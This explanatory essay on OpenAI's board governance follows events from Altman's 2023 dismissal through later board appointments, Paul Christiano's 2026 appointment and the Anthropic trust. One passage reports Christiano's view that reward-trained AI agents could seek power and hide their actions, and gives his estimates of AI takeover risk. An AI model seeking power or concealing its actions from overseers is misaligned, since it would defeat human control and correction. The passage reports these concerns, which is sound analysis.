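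Reid Hoffman used milder language. Robison reported that on 12 December, at the conference where Khosla complained of the "wrong religion", Hoffman called the dismissal "a failure of board governance" and Altman "an amazing CEO". Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, knew its structure from having sat on the board until March 2023. His departure also illustrates a risk of adding investors to such a board, since people who start and fund technology companies often have interests in several, and these can conflict. According to Platformer, Hoffman co-founded a for-profit rival.

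Altman came to a view close to Hoffman's. In January 2025 he described the episode as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", which is very different from alleging a plot to infiltrate and subvert.

Satya Nadella testified about Altman's dismissal in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about a projected return of more than $92 billion. Nadella thought a director should have contacted him before the dismissal, since Microsoft was the largest investor. He said he asked the board afterwards for specific reasons and got none. The American Bazaar quoted him as saying, "This is sort of an amateur city, as far as I'm concerned," and he guessed that "jealousies" were involved.

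Molo suggested that the board had already given the reason in its public statement, which said Altman was not consistently candid. Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, was unconvinced, recalling that people at the time had wondered whether the phrase meant something criminal. Nadella's complaint is the best supported of these criticisms, because WilmerHale and Ilya Sutskever found similar faults in the process. His complaint would apply equally to a board with no effective altruists on it.

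### The threat to sue

On the Saturday, Forbes cited anonymous sources who said some investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and the loss of computing power, according to Oreskovic (2023) in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. By Monday, two sources had told Mathews that several firms were still exploring a case against the directors and would probably share the cost, though nobody could say what the case would allege.

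Reuters confirmed the same day that investors were taking legal advice. *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, also quoted two law professors on the investors' chances. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor." He thought the staff had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said boards "can fire visionary founders". He thought the investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to bring one, because the law gives directors wide latitude to make decisions that turn out badly.

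The investors no longer had a reason to sue once Altman returned two days later. The professors' answers help explain why Sacks wanted a different kind of company. According to the Reuters report, Microsoft, the other investors and the employees together held 98% of OpenAI's operating company, and the nonprofit held 2%. Yet the nonprofit's directors decided to fire Altman and owed the investors no explanation.

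### Two tests for a director

Investors asked for two qualities in a director that are easily confused. Khosla wanted people who understood entrepreneurs, which takes experience, while Sacks wanted people with skin in the game, which usually means a financial stake. Judging the six directors of November 2023 by experience gives very different results from judging them by financial stake.

| Director | Founded or ran a company | Financial stake in OpenAI | Voted to dismiss Altman |
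|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | No |
| Greg Brockman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helen Toner | No | No | Yes |

Of the six directors, only Toner had never founded or run a company, if co-founding OpenAI counts for Sutskever. McCauley, the other director with ties to effective altruism, had done so, though she also held a part-time post at RAND, a policy research organisation. Excluding Toner for inexperience would have left five directors, and three of them, still a majority, wanted Altman out. Altman would have kept his job only if her seat had gone to someone who supported him, which an experienced founder might or might not have done. D'Angelo had ample commercial experience by Khosla's standard, and he voted for the dismissal.

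If the test is a financial stake in OpenAI, only Brockman and Sutskever pass, and they took opposite sides. Altman fails, as do the three independent directors.

OpenAI designed its board so that the independent directors had no financial stake in the company. People take more care when they share the losses, which is generally a good argument for giving directors a stake. But a shareholder can lose only the amount invested, however much harm a badly built system does to everyone else, and even under OpenAI's cap on returns an early investor could gain far more than that amount. Such a stake gives a director a strong reason to protect the company's value but only a weak one to protect outsiders, whom the nonprofit existed to serve.

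It is therefore reasonable to expect some directors on any board to have experience, and OpenAI's board already had a good deal of it. Asking directors to hold a financial stake makes sense only if one has already decided, as Sacks had, that OpenAI should be an ordinary business.

### The directors' duty and the money they needed

David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers hired, explained to the jury in May 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. One of their most important tasks is to select and evaluate the chief executive, and they may dismiss him if they decide he is not advancing the mission.

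The Mendocino Voice reports that Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and had earned at least $300,000 from the case. OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pressed him on his ignorance of AI. Neither point much weakens this part of his testimony, which was a standard account of nonprofit directors' duties. The testimony is a reason to doubt that the directors staged a coup, but it doesn't show that they judged Altman correctly.

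*OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion essay published in Scientific American that winter, objected to the investors more angrily. It described a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" who disliked a personnel decision, and called the outcome a resounding victory for effective accelerationists. The essay overstates their influence. Rich people did try to reverse the decision, and some reportedly planned to use threats, but the board held out against the venture investors and gave way only after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was also an odd champion for effective accelerationism, because he had signed a public warning about extinction from AI and the movement dismisses such warnings.

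The investors' best answer is that a board that cannot keep its staff and funders cannot pursue any mission, however faithful its members are. When the judge in Musk's case asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have made its technology powerful without large amounts of capital, he compared the difference to that between "an ant and a cat". "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he said. Jackson noted to Schizer that the nonprofit's share of the business was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that a more careful board could have got the nonprofit more.

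The directors seem to have accepted the practical argument in the end. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus defends Toner and points out that the directors agreed to step down and restore Altman so that the company would survive. He takes this as evidence of good faith, but it is also evidence that they had not planned for how the people they depended on would react, which is a serious failing in any board about to dismiss a popular chief executive.

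The argument can justify only so much. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's answer if the mission is to build AGI, but easier if the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. Some of the pressure also came from the investors. If they planned to cut off computing power, as Forbes reported, they could not fairly cite the resulting shortage as proof that the directors were unfit. A board that must give way whenever its funders and staff prefer the chief executive has no real power to dismiss one, whether or not its members are effective altruists.

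## Board seats after 2023 and the wider opposition to effective altruists

Both OpenAI directors with ties to effective altruism left the board as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back. OpenAI announced an initial board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed. Taylor co-founded the AI company Sierra and chaired Twitter's board when Elon Musk bought Twitter. Summers, an economist, is a former US Treasury secretary.

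Investors who blamed effective altruism got the result they wanted very quickly, but the people who discussed the new board seem to have been concerned with other issues.

### The candidates in the text thread

On 21 November 2023, while still negotiating his return, Altman texted with Satya Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, about who might join the board. Musk's lawsuit first made the texts public, with the candidates' names blacked out. The technology news site GeekWire published many of the names in May 2026, after Nadella's testimony.

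Most of the candidates were current or former senior executives of large companies. Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested Anne Sweeney, who had run the Disney-ABC Television Group, and Leslie Kilgore, Netflix's former head of marketing. Nadella suggested Ursula Burns, the former chief executive of Xerox, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation. Scott's longer list included the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, but added that he was "not really serious".

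Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He acknowledged in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. That is an ordinary commercial concern, but an odd reason to keep someone off the board of a charity that is supposed to benefit humanity.

Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too risky a choice because he was "so mercurial". Altman called the arrangement "bullshit", but he wanted to save the company and asked the others, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

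Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. According to Lopatto, Microsoft put forward 14 names, and only Desmond-Hellmann later joined the board. By that count, Microsoft didn't pick the directors, but it had more influence than the number implies, because Altman wanted to know whether its executives could accept his choices before he settled on them.

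When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up." WilmerHale's review also found that safety had not caused the dismissal. But Nadella's answer was about keeping OpenAI stable, and a nonprofit's directors also have to judge whether the company is serving its purpose. Microsoft's executives were looking for a different sort of person, so they had no need to reject effective altruists.

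### Who received the seats

In March 2024, OpenAI announced that three new directors would join its board and that Altman would return to it. The company stressed the new directors' experience of "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments" (OpenAI, 2024).

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-founder of Sierra | November 2023 | |
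| Larry Summers | Economist, former Treasury secretary | November 2023 | November 2025 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | March 2024 | |
| Fidji Simo | Head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart | March 2024 | By mid-2026 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | March 2024 (return) | |
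| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | August 2024 | |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | July 2026 | |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | |

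Neither departure had anything to do with effective altruism. Summers resigned after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Simo went to work for Altman, who announced in OpenAI's *Leadership expansion with Fidji Simo* that she would run the company's applications business.

Khosla had wanted directors who understood how companies innovate, and most of the newcomers had founded or run something large. They were a weaker match for Sacks's request for founders and investors with a personal stake in the outcome, because a career in investing is not itself a stake in OpenAI. Ogunlesi had decades of experience in finance, which Xinhua's *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2025) lists among OpenAI's reasons for choosing him. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Vélez was once a partner at Sequoia Capital, one of OpenAI's backers. In *OpenAI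 adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the two bankers' appointments: OpenAI was considering a stock market listing as early as 2027 and wanted directors whom public investors would trust.

Sacks also got about half of the structure he wanted. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its owners now hold ordinary stock, without the old cap on returns. At the time Microsoft held roughly 27%, the OpenAI Foundation 26%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. But according to OpenAI, the Foundation alone still appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace any of them at any time. That check is weak in practice because almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's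 board and would have to remove themselves.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the jury that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's lawyers had called her, but the backgrounds of Taylor and Summers support her point. Her criticism fits the later board less well, because it included Kolter. OpenAI noted when it appointed him that his research is mainly on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of AI models, and he brought more technical knowledge of the subject than either Toner or McCauley. Campbell's other complaint was that OpenAI was breaking up the teams that worked on long-term safety, including her own, when she left at the end of 2024. That is harder to answer with an appointment, because a director can't do those teams' work.

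### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, who thinks people could soon lose control of AI permanently. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models.

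Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards. But the OpenAI Foundation made him a voting member of the nonprofit's board and only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

His ties to effective altruism go back to at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI and disclosed that he was one of its own technical advisers. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of a body that appoints directors at Anthropic, alongside the head of the American arm of Effective Ventures. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that scientists and staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over his expected appointment to the government's AI Safety Institute, partly because of his association with the movement. He was appointed anyway. If the report is right, investors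 were not the only people who objected to effective altruists in positions of authority.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures subjective and said they did not come from a precise model. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, each improvement would make them better or more numerous, so they could find further improvements faster. He thinks this might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligent systems if they build them without better alignment,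 in which case "most people could die."

Khosla had compared the existential risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid killing everyone. If directors had to share his view of that risk, Christiano would be more clearly disqualified than Toner was. Khosla's complaint about policy credentials doesn't apply to Christiano, though, because he helped invent one of the methods OpenAI's products depend on.

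When OpenAI announced Toner's appointment, Greg Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI" (OpenAI, 2021). Five years later the Foundation praised Christiano in similar terms, as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Evidently the Foundation did not treat fear of catastrophe, or a link to effective altruism, as disqualifying.

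Christiano's appointment also met a legal obligation. Before allowing the 2025 restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the first. OpenAI had planned for an existing director to become the second, but Christiano filled the place about seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI needed someone for the role, but it could easily have found a candidate who was less worried about AI.

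### What the safety committee can stop

Christiano's influence depends largely on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which he also joined. Altman led the committee when Nakasone was appointed in 2024, according to Peters in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*. Kolter now chairs it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including both the development and release of models. It can require safety measures, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

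The same settlement, which OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and bars them from weighing stockholders' financial interests. On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than the 2023 board had. Those directors could dismiss Altman, but that was a drastic remedy, and it failed once the staff threatened to leave. A committee can delay one model without having to confront everyone loyal to the chief executive.

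But the danger that worries Christiano most could arise before any release. In November 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. If they later had to slow down for safety, whoever had stolen the methods could race ahead. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly a year.

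A company can do that research for a long time without releasing anything. The committee's authority over development might let it order a pause, but its most clearly stated power is to halt a release. Christiano was also speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people shared his view. He is one member of a committee and one of about eleven directors, whereas Toner was one of six.

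Some of the criticism of Christiano's decision to join OpenAI's nonprofit board came from people who share his fears. One member of the AI safety community, commenting on the forum copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, argued that AI companies had captured the field and that Christiano, by associating himself with OpenAI, was committing himself not to discuss them honestly. His podcast appearance two months later is some evidence against that. The press also still used the old insult "doomer", as in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

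### Sacks's campaign against EA money

There is little evidence of an organised effort to keep effective altruists off company boards. A pseudonymous accelerationist urged founders to keep their boards "e/acc-friendly", and OpenAI's executives worried on Slack about the company's links to effective altruism. Neither amounts to a campaign, and Christiano's appointment would be hard to explain if such a campaign had succeeded. The well-publicised campaign against effective altruism concerned public policy.

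In November 2025, David Sacks, by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks claimed wealthy effective altruists had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder.

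The concentration of funding is fair to point out, and a reader of a think-tank report on AI risk may well want to know who paid for it. Sacks went further and blamed the money for public distrust of AI, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what the donations did. The total also includes money for studying and reducing the risks, so it can't all count as propaganda.

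Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. If he is right, the donors' spending has had very little effect on what the public worries about. He also argued that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy said that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits.

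Sacks blames effective altruists in both his old complaint about OpenAI's board and his newer complaint, but the two complaints would need different remedies. Keeping effective altruists off company boards would not stop them from donating to think tanks, and an AI company with no such directors could still face the laws Sacks opposes.

### Fried's objection to mission directors

In July 2026, Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, made an argument that was more about board seats than effective altruism. He warned prospective shareholders that both OpenAI and Anthropic are controlled by "mission" directors, whom his paper with Reiter calls "agents without principals". In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) wrote that these directors may own little or no stock and are permitted or required to sacrifice profit for humanity's benefit. He thought the danger to investors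 was greater at OpenAI, and doubted that humanity would gain much in return.

Fried's precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose experiment with independent directors he calls a spectacular failure. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to share control with independent directors whom it could not remove and who chose their own successors. They could protect the brand's integrity and "social mission" whatever the cost to Unilever. In 2022 the directors sued Unilever after it sold the brand's Israeli business, which undid their decision to stop sales in the occupied West Bank.

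The Ben & Jerry's case shows how badly owners and self-appointed guardians can fall out. It is weaker evidence on whether an AI company should have such guardians, because a quarrel over ice cream mainly hurts the company, while a badly controlled AI system could harm people who have never bought anything from its maker. Unlike the guardians at Ben & Jerry's, the OpenAI Foundation also owns a large part of the business, so it loses money when its directors damage the company, even if the directors personally do not.

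The agreements with Delaware and California confirm that Fried is right about the rules. People who buy shares in a public offering will at least be able to read those rules first, as OpenAI's early investors could read the warning in its purple box. His argument gives them a reason to pay less for the shares. It applies as much to a retired general or a banker as to an effective altruist, since any of these directors could put the mission before the stockholders.

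### Anthropic's trust and Jaan Tallinn's lesson

Anthropic's version of this arrangement is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Christiano once served. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one and rising to a majority of the board within four years. Stockholders choose the others and, with a large enough majority, can change the arrangement.

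Anthropic's trustees and directors are chosen separately, and the two groups have different backgrounds. Several of the first trustees had worked in or close to effective altruism, but the trust gave its first board seat, in 2024, to Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent, and another in 2025 to Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Khosla would have little reason to object to either man's experience, and the two appointments do not suggest an effort to fill Anthropic's board with effective altruists.

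After Altman's dismissal, Tallinn, one of the donors in Weiss-Blatt's account, told Semafor that OpenAI's crisis had exposed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism, and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. He had put both money and hope into a similar company, having led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The venture capitalists wanted different directors or a conventional company, but Tallinn's objection would apply to either, because both leave public safety to people inside the company.

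Christiano, who sits on the board, takes a similar view. He wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, and believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. The 2025 agreements move slightly from voluntary promises towards public oversight by requiring OpenAI to tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, but the Foundation's directors still choose new directors.
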